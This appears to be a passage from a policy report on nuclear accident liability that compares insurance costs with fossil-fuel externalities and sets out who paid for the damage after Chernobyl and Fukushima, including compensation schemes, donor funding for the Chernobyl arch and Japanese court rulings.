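- 95 reactors: 1.3 cents
- One reactor: $1.25

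Covering the same accident can therefore add a small percentage to the price of electricity or multiply it many times. Sharing the capital makes cover affordable, but it can weaken each operator's reason to be careful, as in the US pool.

Insurers could provide another $10 billion to $15 billion of cover for 0.1 to 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage*, an industry page with figures from April 2026. For a reactor that produces 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year, this is $7 million to $14 million annually. If an accident used up the whole cover, that premium would equal the expected loss only if the yearly chance of an accident were between 1 in 2,100 and 1 in 700, which is far higher than engineers estimate. Insurers evidently charge a great deal for uncertainty and capital. This partial cover would cost at least ten times the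 Congressional Budget Office's estimate of the whole subsidy, and it would exclude injuries that appear up to thirty years later.

The subsidy is therefore small if it means the expected damage that operators don't pay for, at least by the engineers' estimates of accident probability. It is much larger if it means the premiums they would have to pay for full cover. The first measure is the relevant one for making operators bear the cost of the risks they create, while the second matters for victims, who need the money to be available when they claim.

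### The reply that other energy sources leave costs uncovered too

The World Nuclear Association argues that the state is the insurer of last resort for everything in an industrial society, so critics are wrong to call this a subsidy for nuclear power in particular. Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"* quotes the economist Geoffrey Rothwell, who thinks the US pool protects the public better because other hazardous companies can also go bankrupt without paying all their victims.

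This holds only for companies that would be too small to pay even without a cap. A large utility with a cap can keep assets that a chemical company of the same size would have to pay to its victims.

The comparison with fossil fuels is stronger. In their Canadian article, Heyes and Liston-Heyes cite a 1992 study that puts the uncovered cost of electricity at 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for existing coal plants with scrubbers and 1.4 cents for efficient gas plants, in 1995 Canadian money. They estimate that the nuclear cap leaves out at most 1.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 2.8 to 3.6 cents if the worst accident would cost C$100 billion.

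If we assume, more pessimistically, that a major accident costs €430 billion and happens once in 11,000 reactor-years, the expected damage is €39 million a year per reactor. That is about 0.6 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, still less than the estimates for coal and gas. With the German study's €6,090 billion, it would be about 8 cents, more than either. On expected cost, the industry's reply holds against fossil fuels unless both the damage and the odds are close to the worst anyone has suggested. These figures cover only accidents and leave out any uncovered costs of mining and waste.

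Dams resemble reactors more closely, because dam failures are also rare and can do more damage than the owner could pay for. None of these studies estimates the cost of dam failures in the same way, so the comparison remains untested. They also don't compare nuclear power with wind and solar, which cannot cause an accident on this scale.

Even where the reply is right, it is a reason to charge coal and gas plants for the harm they do. It does not justify sparing reactor operators the cost of an accident, because a subsidy to coal does not make reactor operators more careful.

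## Who paid after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and burned, and its radioactivity reached most of Europe. Julia Schwartz, then head of legal affairs at the NEA, reports estimates of hundreds of billions of dollars in costs over twenty years, but no precise figure, in *International Nuclear Third Party Liability Law* (2006), a chapter in a book by the NEA and the IAEA. These estimates are of the same order of magnitude as the French institute's €430 billion for a hypothetical major accident.

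The Soviet state owned and ran the plant. No law or treaty capped its liability, but it refused to pay any victim abroad, and Western European governments compensated their own farmers instead. Soviet taxpayers paid for the damage at home, followed after 1991 by taxpayers in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. Foreign donors paid for most of the steel arch that now covers the destroyed reactor.

### Why foreign victims had no claim

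The Soviet Union had no nuclear liability act in 1986, so its own citizens had no special right to compensation. It belonged to neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention, so foreigners could not claim compensation under either treaty.

Schwartz quotes the legal scholar Vanda Lamm, who writes that some people thought foreign victims would at least have had a chance of payment if the Soviet Union had joined the Vienna Convention. That chance would have been small. The table compares the treaty sums Schwartz gives, in 2006 dollars, with damage of $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" can mean.

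| Treaty sum | Amount | Share of $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, the most an operator owed | $21.6 million | 0.01% |
| Vienna, the least an operator owed | About $50 million | 0.025% |
| Paris and Brussels together, with public money | $432 million | 0.2% |

About 300,000 people claimed compensation in Germany alone. If they had split the Vienna Convention's minimum liability, each would have received about $167. They would probably not have qualified for it, because West Germany belonged to the Paris Convention and nothing yet linked the two treaties. The Vienna Convention had only 11 members by the end of the 1980s. It would have allowed the Soviet Union to accept higher or unlimited liability, but would not have required it to.

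Without a treaty, a government could still have relied on customary international law, the rules that states treat as binding because they have long followed them. The usual precedent for pollution that crosses a border is the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941. Fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged farmland in Washington State, and the tribunal held that a state must not let its territory be used to cause serious harm of this kind in another state. The Soviet Union had joined a 1979 convention on air pollution across borders, but it is doubtful whether that convention covers radioactivity.

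In the same book, the German nuclear lawyer Norbert Pelzer says he thinks these principles were too vague even to oblige the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours promptly. A claim for money would have rested on much the same principles and faced more obstacles.

A government seeking compensation would probably have had to show that the Soviet Union had failed in its duty to prevent the harm. Pelzer points out that no binding international rules on reactor safety existed before Chernobyl. States wrote safety codes together, but each chose whether to follow them, so there was no agreed standard for judging a Soviet reactor. Strict liability would have removed the need to prove a breach, but for reactors it existed only in the nuclear liability treaties and in national law.

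**Proving the loss.** The Soviet Union asserted that the accident had released nothing harmful to other states. Many of the losses abroad also depended on decisions by the victims' own governments. In West Germany, the federal government's advisers accepted up to 500 becquerels of radioactive iodine in a litre of milk, while the state of Hesse allowed 20. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) Milk that was unsaleable in Hesse could therefore be sold in a neighbouring state, and the Soviet Union could have blamed Hesse for the difference.

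The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states accept its authority, and the Soviet Union had not. The Trail Smelter case, by contrast, went to a tribunal because Canada agreed to arbitration.

No state brought a claim against the Soviet Union. Governments may also have been wary of setting a precedent, although this is a guess about their motives. West Germany, Sweden and the UK all ran reactors. If one of them had established that a state owes its neighbours the full cost of a nuclear accident, the same rule would have applied to an accident of its own. The liability caps in the Paris Convention would not have protected these governments, because the caps cover operators and do not limit claims between states.

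The first legal response was a convention on early notification of accidents, which negotiators from 62 countries agreed in about a month in the summer of 1986. It requires a country to report a release that could matter for another state's safety, but Pelzer reads it as letting the country where the accident happened decide whether a release meets that test. He thinks the Soviet Union would probably have stayed silent even if the convention had been in force, and would have broken no rule by doing so. Changes to the liability treaties came later and more slowly.

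### Having no cap and having no liability

No liability cap applied to Chernobyl, but the Soviet Union accepted no duty to pay foreign victims, so they did worse than they would have under even a very low cap. Removing a cap helps victims only if they have a right to claim, a court that will hear them, and a defendant the court can make pay.

The accident is poor evidence on whether liability makes operators careful. Harm to farmers in Bavaria added nothing to the Soviet Union's expected loss, but harm to farmers in Ukraine did, because the state owned the farmland, the hospitals and the housing as well as the reactor. The Soviet state as a whole therefore had a larger stake in the plant's safety than any Western utility had under its cap, and the accident happened anyway. This doesn't show that a large stake fails to produce much care, because the people who designed and ran the reactor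 did not pay for the damage out of their own budgets, and one accident can't show how many others a different rule would have prevented.

Unlike a state, a private operator has managers who answer to owners who lose money in an accident. A foreign court can also often seize a company's assets, but rarely a state's.

### The Soviet Union and its successors

More than 100,000 people left their homes in the first weeks, mostly from within 30 kilometres of the plant, and Soviet authorities moved many more in later years. The accident contaminated tens of thousands of square kilometres of farmland. Victims in the Soviet Union had to trust their government to compensate them "in one form or another", as Schwartz puts it.

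In 1991, Belarus, Russia and Ukraine each passed laws that gave clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of contaminated areas benefits such as pensions, monthly payments and health care. The Soviet Union, which had built and run the reactor, broke up at the end of that year, and the three new countries had to pay for these benefits. For a claimant, this is similar to the bankruptcy of a company, except that the three countries were themselves the largest unpaid creditors and inherited the debts.

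The Chernobyl Forum, made up of eight United Nations bodies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, reported in 2005 that Belarus had spent about 22% of its national budget on Chernobyl in 1991 and about 6% in 2002. Its spending from 1991 to 2003 totaled more than $13 billion. Ukraine was still spending between 5% and 7% of its budget each year. As many as 7 million people in the three countries were receiving benefits, compared with the 5 million who, according to Schwartz, still lived in contaminated areas.

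Belarus had no nuclear power station at the time, but it bore a large part of the cost of a risk the Soviet government in Moscow had taken with a plant in neighbouring Ukraine. If the accident had happened ten years later, when Belarus and Ukraine were separate countries, Belarus would have been a foreign victim with as little claim to compensation as Sweden had.

People entitled to benefits did not always receive them. The Soviet authorities called up Anatoliy Burdov in October 1986 for emergency work at the plant, and he was later awarded compensation for the damage to his health. The Russian authorities did not pay it in full. He won a court order in 1997, but they did not comply until 2001, after he had complained to the European Court of Human Rights. The court ruled in his favour in 2002 and awarded him €3,000. Russia accepted that it owed Burdov compensation, but the Soviet Union never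 accepted that it owed any to foreign claimants.

Estimates of the total loss are much higher than what governments spent. Belarus put its loss at $235 billion over thirty years, or about $7.8 billion a year, but its spending from 1991 to 2003 averaged about $1 billion a year. If both figures are roughly right, most of the loss was in things that people and the state went without, such as harvests from closed farmland and electricity from Belarus's cancelled nuclear programme, and never appeared in a budget.

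These totals are weak for several reasons:

- Soviet prices were set by planners, and high inflation and unstable exchange rates followed in the 1990s, so converting the losses into dollars is partly guesswork.
- Income that never arrived depends on what would have happened without the accident, and the whole Soviet economy collapsed five years later for other reasons.
- The governments that made the estimates were also asking other countries for help, which gave them a reason to choose high figures.
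- Benefits measure what politicians promised, and many recipients qualified because of where they lived or worked, without having to show an illness.

Some of the compensation went to people whom radiation had not harmed, while some people with a real illness received little. Under a liability system, each claimant would have had to prove that the accident caused their loss. That would have greatly reduced the number of recipients, probably excluding many people whose cancers the radiation did cause.

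### What Western governments paid their farmers

Outside the Soviet Union, the most common losses were in food. Governments restricted the sale of contaminated milk, vegetables and meat, and farmers who had followed the rules wanted compensation for what they could not sell.

Section 38 of West Germany's Atomic Energy Act, already in force at the time of the accident, gives people a claim against the federal government if a foreign operator or its state does not compensate them for nuclear damage. The 300,000 German claims relied on it, and it is still in use. Game meat with more than 600 becquerels of caesium per kilogram may not be sold, and in 2025 FIM-Portal, a catalogue of German public services, had instructions for claiming compensation for it from the Federal Office of Administration in Cologne. The office pays for the meat and the radiation test but not for destroying the carcass.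 *HA 2022 Entwurf Kapitel 1605 Nukleare Sicherheit und Strahlenschutz* (2022), a draft of the environment ministry's budget for nuclear safety, set aside €330,000 for these Chernobyl claims that year.

The sum is tiny, but it covered losses that arose 36 years after the accident, long past the ten-year limit in the 1963 Vienna Convention. A state that pays its own citizens can ignore the time limits that insurers need. This costs little when the late claims are for wild boar, but late claims for cancer would cost far more.

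Austria had no treaty or law that helped victims. The Austrian lawyer Monika Hinteregger writes that the public discovered the deficiencies of the country's 1964 nuclear liability law after Chernobyl, and parliament replaced it with a law that took effect in 1999. In the meantime the government used its disaster fund. A finance ministry ordinance of December 1987 provided federal aid to people the accident had harmed.

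The aid had limits, as a case in the legal database JUSLINE shows. In August 1998, a claimant asked the government to help pay for disposing of 213,475 kilograms of milk powder stored in Upper Austria. The claimant's share of the disposal costs was 1.9 million schillings (about €139,000), and it asked for 75% of that. The authority refused, and the claimant went to court. The claim had to meet the terms of a scheme the government had created after the accident, whereas under strict liability the claimant would have had to prove only that the accident had caused the cost.

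In the UK, the government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep in upland areas, where the animals grazed on contaminated grass. The restrictions at first affected nearly 10,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep, and the last ones ended in 2012. In the later years, farmers received £1.30 for each sheep that required a radiation check before sale. This compensated them for some of the work of handling the animals, but farmers argued that it did not make up for the lower prices buyers paid.

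In Sweden, the main problem was reindeer, because they eat lichen, which absorbs caesium easily. The government compensated herders, many of them Sami, for meat they could not sell. In 1987 it raised the legal limit for reindeer meat from 300 to 1,500 becquerels per kilogram. The health argument for the change was reasonable because Swedes ate little reindeer on average, but the change also meant that the state had to buy much less meat. A government that both pays for a loss and decides what counts as one has a reason to set the limit high. If a foreign operator were paying instead, other governments could increase its costs by setting their limits low.

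None of these payments came from the Soviet budget, so they did nothing to make the Soviet Union bear the costs its reactors imposed on others. They also weakened the pressure for a claim against it. Farmers compensated by their own governments had no reason to keep complaining about Moscow, and only the governments still had losses to recover.

### Who paid for the shelter

Soviet workers covered the ruined reactor with a concrete shelter, known as the sarcophagus, within months of the explosion. The shelter was unstable, and in the 1990s newly independent Ukraine could not afford to replace it. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), a development bank owned by many governments, led the fundraising for a replacement. Workers slid the new steel arch, called the New Safe Confinement, over the old shelter in 2016 and finished it in 2019. Donors had put €1.61 billion into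 the fund that paid for it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Paris donor conference raises EUR 303 mln to restore Chornobyl NSC* (2026).

The arch is only part of the cost of the site. Since 1995 the EBRD has raised more than €2.5 billion from donors, much of it from the G7 countries, and added over €700 million of its own, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *G7 nations to provide EUR 260 mln for urgent repairs to Chornobyl* (2026). That makes at least €3.2 billion for safety and decommissioning projects linked to the site.

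Better liability rules would not have done much to prevent this. Nuclear liability law leaves the operator to pay for its own wrecked site, so someone else has to pay if the operator can't. After Chernobyl, the payers were mostly countries that another release might reach. Paying was in their own interest and probably bought a great deal of safety for the money. But it reversed the principle of internalization, since governments paid according to how wealthy and how worried they were, and the Soviet ministry that created the risk no longer existed.

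On the night of 14 February 2025, a Russian drone hit the arch, damaging about 200 square metres of panels and making a hole of about 15 square metres in the cladding. The fire did more harm. Firefighters had to cut 130 openings, totalling about 130 square metres, to reach it, according to a plant manager quoted in Delo.ua's *Поврежденное российским дроном защитное укрытие Чернобыльской АЭС планируют восстановить*. Damp now gets in through these openings and could corrode the steel. The arch has also lost its seal, so workers can't start dismantling the unstable old shelter inside, which would take at least eight years once the arch works again.

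The estimated cost rose quickly. Late in 2025, Delo.ua gave a preliminary figure of over €25 million, which may have covered only the first repairs. By April 2026 the EBRD was asking for about €500 million. Interfax-Ukraine's *ЄБРР хоче зібрати до кінця 2027р. порядку EUR500 млн для повного відновлення* reports that the bank's president, Odile Renaud-Basso, called this a rough figure and said nobody had yet made a detailed estimate. She wanted firm commitments by the end of 2027 so that the main work could run from 2028 to 2030, before corrosion does lasting damage.

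Accounts differ on how urgent the repairs are. The US State Department warned in spring 2026 that without them, highly radioactive material might leak into Europe. Renaud-Basso said in November that there was no immediate danger but that corrosion would make the material inside much harder and more expensive to manage, according to NV's *«Это не только проблема Украины». Президент ЕБРР заявила о нехватке средств* (2026). Her account fits the engineering better, and it also explains why money came slowly, since a government can put off paying to deal with corrosion for a year with little visible effect.

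In October 2026 the G7 countries promised €260 million. At a conference in Paris on 9 November, the total reached €303 million from 14 countries and international organisations, according to the EBRD (2026). That total seems to include the G7 promise, in which case the conference added about €43 million. France's share is €40 million, and the United States had offered up to $100 million in April, according to Boursorama's *Ukraine* (2026), an AFP report. About €200 million of the preliminary estimate is still missing, less whatever the EBRD's Chernobyl account already held. The French finance minister hopes to raise the rest by spring 2027.

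Contributions of this kind are voluntary, so each government has a reason to let the others pay. The Brussels convention avoids that problem among its members by fixing each country's share before any accident, but it covers only compensation for victims of accidents at their own reactors. No treaty sets countries' shares of the cost of looking after a ruined reactor in another country.

The plant's operator is not liable for the damage either, because the treaties do not hold operators responsible for damage caused by armed conflict. In any case, the operator is a Ukrainian state enterprise that Russia attacked. Ukraine's energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, says Russia must pay the final bill and wants to use Russian assets for it. Renaud-Basso has said war reparations might one day cover the cost. Making Russia pay would require it to accept a judgment against itself, or other governments to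 seize its property. The claims that nobody brought in 1986 would have required the same of the Soviet Union.

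## Who paid after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear power plant on Japan's north-east coast. Three reactors melted down, and more than 160,000 people left their homes. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had private shareholders and lenders and no liability cap, so it owed full compensation to anyone who could prove a loss. This makes the accident the only large test of unlimited liability for a private operator.

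By August 2026 TEPCO had received about ¥11.7 trillion ($74 billion at that spring's exchange rate) through the Japanese government to pay victims. TEPCO, other nuclear companies and electricity customers are repaying most of it over several decades, without interest.

### The law before the accident

Japan's *Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1961) combines strict liability and channelling with no cap.

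The operator must also hold financial security for each site. A change in the law raised the amount for power stations from ¥60 billion to ¥120 billion in January 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan revises nuclear liability laws*. TEPCO provided its security through two contracts, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Japan's Compensation System for Nuclear Damage* (2012). Private insurers covered ordinary accidents, and the government, for a fee, covered what the insurers would not, including earthquakes and tsunamis. The first layer of money after the accident therefore came from the government, and the insurers had no financial stake in how well TEPCO protected its plant against a tsunami.

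If an operator owes more than its security, section 16 of the Act requires the government to help it pay, provided the government judges that help is necessary for the Act's aims and the Diet, Japan's parliament, authorizes the money. Those aims are to protect victims and to contribute to "the sound development of the nuclear industry". From 1961, Japanese operators could therefore expect state help after a large accident, although they could not know how much or on what terms.

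### Why the disaster exemption did not apply

Like the Convention on Supplementary Compensation (CSC), the Act exempts an operator from liability after "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character". If the exemption had applied, the government would still have had a duty to help the victims, but the Act doesn't set an amount. TEPCO had an argument for exemption because the earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0. But earthquakes of similar or greater strength had struck Chile, Alaska and Sumatra in the previous half-century or so, and the government treated TEPCO as liable from the start.

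TEPCO also had a practical reason not to insist on the exemption. The rescue law that the Diet passed in August 2011 offers aid only to operators liable under the 1961 Act. If TEPCO had argued in court that it owed nothing, it would have weakened its claim to that aid.

### How the rescue works

The 2011 law, Japan's *Nuclear Damage Compensation Facilitation Corporation Act*, set up a public body that this section calls the fund. Money passes through it in these steps:

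1. The government gives the fund bonds that pay no interest and that the fund cannot sell to anyone else.
2. When TEPCO expects its payments to victims to exceed the money it has received, it asks the fund for more. The fund cashes some of the bonds with the government and gives TEPCO the money as a grant.
3. TEPCO pays the victims.
4. Every company that runs power reactors pays the fund a general contribution each year, as does the company that reprocesses their fuel. TEPCO pays a special contribution on top.
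5. The fund pays its surplus to the Treasury until it has returned the full value of the bonds it cashed.

In August 2026 TEPCO announced its 172nd request for financial assistance, an average of about one a month. Before that day's grant of ¥4.8 billion, it had received ¥188.9 billion under its indemnity contracts with the government and ¥11,552.4 billion in grants, according to TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026). The indemnity was therefore about 1.6% of the total. It probably exceeded ¥120 billion because that amount of security applies to each site, and the evacuation zones also surrounded TEPCO's neighbouring plant, Fukushima Daini.

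TEPCO receives the money as grants, so it does not have an ¥11.6 trillion loan on its books, which would probably have made it insolvent. It must pay whatever contributions the fund sets each year. The law requires the fund to consider TEPCO's income and spending and set its special contribution as high as possible without endangering the electricity supply. The yearly payment therefore depends more on TEPCO's profits than on the damage. If the accident had done another ¥1 trillion of damage, TEPCO would mainly have had to pay for longer.

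The repayment rules set no deadline and charge no interest. If the fund returned the ¥11.55 trillion in equal yearly payments over thirty years, it would pay ¥385 billion a year. Those payments would be worth ¥9.9 trillion at the start if the government could otherwise earn 1% on its money, and ¥8.6 trillion if it could earn 2%. Taxpayers would thus bear 14% to 25% of the cost even if everyone repaid in full.

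The grants could only go towards compensation, but TEPCO also needed capital to stay in business, so in July 2012 the fund bought ¥1 trillion of new TEPCO shares and took control of the company. The fund still holds more than half of TEPCO, which needs government approval of its business plans to keep receiving aid, according to Kyodo's *Struggling TEPCO looks to expand alliances to secure growth capital*. The government approved the latest plan in January 2026.

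### What other companies and customers pay

Companies that had nothing to do with Fukushima pay for it through the general contributions. The fund must collect enough to cover its long-term costs without placing an "extreme burden" on electricity users. It divides the total according to the scale and type of each company's nuclear business and "other circumstances". The law doesn't require the fund to charge companies with safer plants less.

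Operators in the US pool know before any accident that they will share its cost, whereas Japanese operators found out five months after Fukushima. Their contributions to Fukushima's costs are more like a tax on the industry. The contributions also go towards future accidents, because any operator whose liability exceeds its security can apply to the same fund.

Companies can recover much of what they pay by raising their prices. Since 2020 the government has also collected some of the compensation money through grid fees, so even customers of a supplier with no nuclear plants contribute. The government argues that operators should have been saving for an accident before 2011, and that their customers paid too little for electricity in those years. In the terms of the economic models, this is a premium collected after the accident. It cannot have made anyone more careful beforehand, and it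 falls partly on people who never bought the underpriced electricity.

### The official total and who bears it

The government expects the accident to cost ¥23.4 trillion, including compensation, decontamination and decommissioning, according to The Japan News' *Tepco's Rebuilding Still Far from Complete* (2026). It expects TEPCO to bear about ¥17 trillion of that, leaving about ¥6.4 trillion, or 27%, for the state and the other companies. In 2021 the official total was ¥21.5 trillion, as Lee reported in *Japan Invests 138 Trillion Won So Far in Handling Fukushima Nuclear Accident*.

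In January 2026, TEPCO estimated its compensation bill at ¥13.67 trillion, according to Japan IR's *Certification of Revision of the Fifth Comprehensive Special Business Plan* (2026), an automated summary of the company's plan. This overlaps with the ¥23.4 trillion, so the two should not be added together. The estimate includes decontamination costs, because public bodies clean up the land and then bill TEPCO. By August, TEPCO had received 86% of the estimate, leaving about ¥1.9 trillion to come.

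TEPCO is supposed to pay ¥500 billion a year, about ¥200 billion for compensation and ¥300 billion for decommissioning. At that rate, paying ¥17 trillion would take 34 years, although TEPCO has already paid part of it. In its editorial *TEPCO's Restructuring Plan* (2026), The Japan News doubts that the company can find the money. TEPCO expects each reactor it restarts at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant to add about ¥100 billion a year to its profits, and its projections rely on restarting two. The first ran for only five hours in January 2026 before an alarm led TEPCO to shut it down.

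The government intends to recover the cost of decontamination by selling the fund's TEPCO shares for more than the fund paid. Japan had spent ¥4.8 trillion on decontamination by 2021, according to Lee. To make that much profit, the fund would have to sell its stake, which it bought for ¥1 trillion, for ¥5.8 trillion. In April 2026 the stock market valued TEPCO's ordinary shares at about ¥1 trillion. The fund's stake may be worth more than half of that, because its preferred shares can be converted into many more ordinary ones, but the share price would still have to rise a great deal.

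Even if the government sold its TEPCO shares at a profit, TEPCO would not be paying in the ordinary sense. The profit would belong to the public, which took the risk of buying the shares in 2012, and the government could have spent that money on something else. The plan also gives the government a financial interest in restarting TEPCO's reactors, while its own regulator has to judge whether they can restart.

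Decommissioning takes place on TEPCO's own site, so the company would have to pay for it under any liability rule, as long as it stayed solvent. Nobody knows how much it will cost. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*, a report on the website Nippon.com, puts the melted fuel and debris in the three reactors at about 880 tons. Two trial retrievals brought out about 0.9 grams, and preparing for large-scale removal should take another 12 to 15 years, according to METI's *Important Stories on Decommissioning* (2026), a brochure from Japan's industry ministry. TEPCO does not expect to start full removal before 2037. According to the editorial in The Japan News, the cost will unavoidably exceed ¥8 trillion. Every extra trillion would equal two more years of TEPCO's payments.

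| Cost | Who provides the money first | Who bears it in the end |
|---|---|---|
| The first ¥188.9 billion of compensation | Government, under indemnity contracts | Taxpayers, less the fees TEPCO paid |
| Other compensation | Government, through the fund | TEPCO, other nuclear companies and electricity customers; taxpayers lose the interest |
| Decontamination | Government, through the fund | The public, from the sale of TEPCO shares and from taxes if the sale falls short |
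| Decommissioning | TEPCO | TEPCO's owners and customers; probably taxpayers if it cannot pay |

When TEPCO bears a cost, the state loses as well, because it owns more than half of the company. The private shareholders have lost control, and under the latest plan they would continue to receive no dividends and their stake would shrink when the fund converts its shares. The lenders have done much better because TEPCO never went bankrupt, so they did not have to share the loss. The plan calls for banks to keep lending.

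### How people claimed

A victim could apply to TEPCO directly, ask a public committee to mediate, or sue. The committee, set up under the 1961 Act, also issued guidelines between April 2011 and March 2012 on which losses TEPCO should pay for. The guidelines are not binding, but both sides can rely on them in court, which gave TEPCO a reason to follow them.

TEPCO's first application form for compensation was 60 pages long and came with a 160-page guide. The company also asked for receipts and proof of income from people who had fled a disaster zone. After strong criticism, it simplified the forms. In September 2011 the government began to pay some victims itself and took over their claims against TEPCO, up to the amount it paid.

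By late October 2012, TEPCO had settled about 298,000 of the 373,000 applications from evacuees and businesses. It had paid out ¥1.33 trillion, eleven times the financial security for the site, in less than twenty months. If every claimant had gone to court, resolving the claims would probably have taken many years.

TEPCO's *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025) gives the figures as of April 2025. The last column shows the average payout per case, and one person may have had several cases.

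| Claimants | Settled cases | Paid | Average per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 1,129,000 | ¥3,541.5 billion | ¥3.1 million |
| Individuals, for voluntary evacuation | 1,986,000 | ¥447.1 billion | ¥225,000 |
| Companies and sole traders, including decontamination | 496,000 | ¥7,408.8 billion | ¥14.9 million |

The last row accounts for almost two-thirds of the money. TRT World's *Tokyo court only holds utility responsible to compensate Fukushima evacuees* reports that the guidelines base compensation mostly on distance from the plant and on radiation levels, and that this has divided communities. A family on one side of a boundary could receive far more than its neighbours on the other. These criteria also explain the low average for voluntary evacuation. Fixed categories let TEPCO pay hundreds of thousands of people quickly, but the payments matched individual losses poorly, and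 people who felt underpaid had to go to court.

Some losses are difficult to attribute to the accident. China banned Japanese seafood after TEPCO began releasing treated water from the plant into the sea in 2023. It partly lifted the ban in November 2025, then reimposed it the same month over the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. A scallop exporter who lost sales in August 2025 could blame the release, and so the accident, but that link would be harder to prove for sales lost in December.

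### What the courts decided

More than 12,000 people have joined dozens of lawsuits against TEPCO and the government, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (2026). The claims against TEPCO rest on strict liability. To win against the government, plaintiffs have to show that it wrongly failed to make TEPCO protect the plant and that this failure caused the accident.

Lower courts disagreed about whether the government was liable. The Tokyo District Court held it liable along with TEPCO in March 2018, and the Sapporo District Court did the same in March 2020. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the government was not liable. Later rulings have followed it, mainly on causation. The courts reason that even if the ministry had ordered a higher seawall, TEPCO would have designed it for the tsunami that experts then expected, and the actual tsunami would probably have flooded the plant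 anyway. In January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed the appeals in nine more group lawsuits.

Two district courts ruled the same way later that year. Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026) describes the first case, and the Korean broadcaster SBS's *일본 법원 "도쿄전력, 후쿠시마 원전 피해 주민 212명에 5억 원 배상"* (2026) describes the second.

| Court | Plaintiffs | Claimed | TEPCO must pay | Average award |
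|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka, September 2026 | 221 | ¥2.9 billion | ¥90 million to 103 people | ¥870,000 |
| Tokyo, October 2026 | 233 | ¥4.7 billion | ¥63 million to 212 people | ¥300,000 |

The awards were 3% and 1% of what the plaintiffs sought. The plaintiffs may have received more in total, since many could also apply for payments under the guidelines. The Tokyo court accepted that people outside the official zones had acted reasonably in leaving to avoid radiation, and that the accident had harmed those who stayed by making them afraid. Strict liability therefore got these plaintiffs some money, but it did not determine how much they should receive for fear and disruption.

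The Osaka case is useful for comparing two liability rules because the same people sued both TEPCO and the government over the same accident. The court held TEPCO liable regardless of negligence, and 103 people won compensation. To win against the government, the plaintiffs had to prove that better regulation would have prevented the accident, and they won nothing. This supports the argument for strict liability that the drafters of the Paris Convention made in 1960. But strict liability also meant that the court did not have to decide whether TEPCO had been careless. Akiko Morimatsu, one of the plaintiffs, said that evacuees wanted the government to accept responsibility first.

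In August 2026, another group of plaintiffs, 176 people who had moved to Hokkaido, settled with TEPCO for an undisclosed sum and dropped their claims against the government, according to Jiji Press' *Fukushima N-Plant Evacuees Settle with TEPCO* (2026). TEPCO apologized to them. Seiichi Nakate, who led the group, said the settlement was far from enough but that its members could not bear any more exhaustion. More than 22,600 people were still displaced in May 2026, about 82% of them outside Fukushima prefecture, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026).

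Because the Supreme Court ruled that the government was not liable, taxpayers do not owe any of the compensation outright. The government advances nearly all the money but is entitled to get most of it back.

TEPCO's shareholders sued its former executives, and in 2022 a court ordered four of them to pay ¥13 trillion for failing to prevent the accident. The Tokyo High Court overturned this on 6 June 2025 because it found that they could not reasonably have predicted such a large tsunami. The four will owe nothing unless the Supreme Court restores the award. Even the full award would have recovered very little money. If each executive had owned ¥1 billion, the four could have paid 0.03% of it. It might still have influenced other managers, who can lose everything they own even when that is a tiny part of the damage.

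### Foreign victims and the CSC

Japan belonged to none of the nuclear liability treaties in 2011, so no treaty required foreign courts to leave claims against TEPCO to Japanese courts. Foreigners could sue in Japan, because its 1961 Act does not restrict claims by nationality or by where the harm happened. But US Navy sailors who had helped with relief work off the coast sued TEPCO in California, and American judges spent years on the case before deciding that it belonged in Japan.

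In November 2014 the Diet approved Japan's entry into the CSC. Japan would contribute up to ¥4 billion after an accident abroad and could receive up to ¥7 billion after an accident in Japan if damage exceeded about ¥47 billion, according to The Japan Times (2014). If Japan had received the full ¥7 billion under this rule after the 2011 accident, it would have been 0.06% of what TEPCO had received by 2026.

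For Japan, as for the UK, the treaty matters more for its rules on courts and suppliers. A case like the sailors' would now have to start in Japan, although the rule does not bind courts in China or South Korea. The Japan Times suggested that joining the treaty could encourage foreign companies to help with the clean-up at Fukushima.

### Did unlimited liability work?

Ximena Vásquez-Maignan, a lawyer at the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, wrote in 2012 that one could "only be impressed" by how efficiently the Japanese government had tried to meet victims' needs. She partly credited the law, which made it immediately clear that claims should go to TEPCO. Victims have received nearly a hundred times the ¥120 billion security, which supports her assessment. The current US cap of $16.3 billion would have covered about 22% of those payments.

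But the money came from the state's decision to help TEPCO, and the state could have made the same decision if TEPCO's liability had been capped. Unlimited liability gave the state a measure of how much to provide. The grants follow what TEPCO owes, so when a court or the committee accepts a new kind of loss, TEPCO can ask the fund for more. Under a cap, victims would have had no legal claim above it, and politicians would have had to decide how much to give them, as they did after Chernobyl. Unlimited liability also gave Japan a reason to charge TEPCO for decades, which would have been harder to justify if the company had already paid everything it owed.

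The objection to rescuing TEPCO is that it removed much of the reason to be careful. An OECD presentation (2012) described government support as necessary, although it went "against market rules and principle of self-responsibility". But TEPCO's liability was far more than it could pay, so it could not have been made to pay for most of the damage, whatever the state did. The rescue could only weaken deterrence by removing the threat of bankruptcy.

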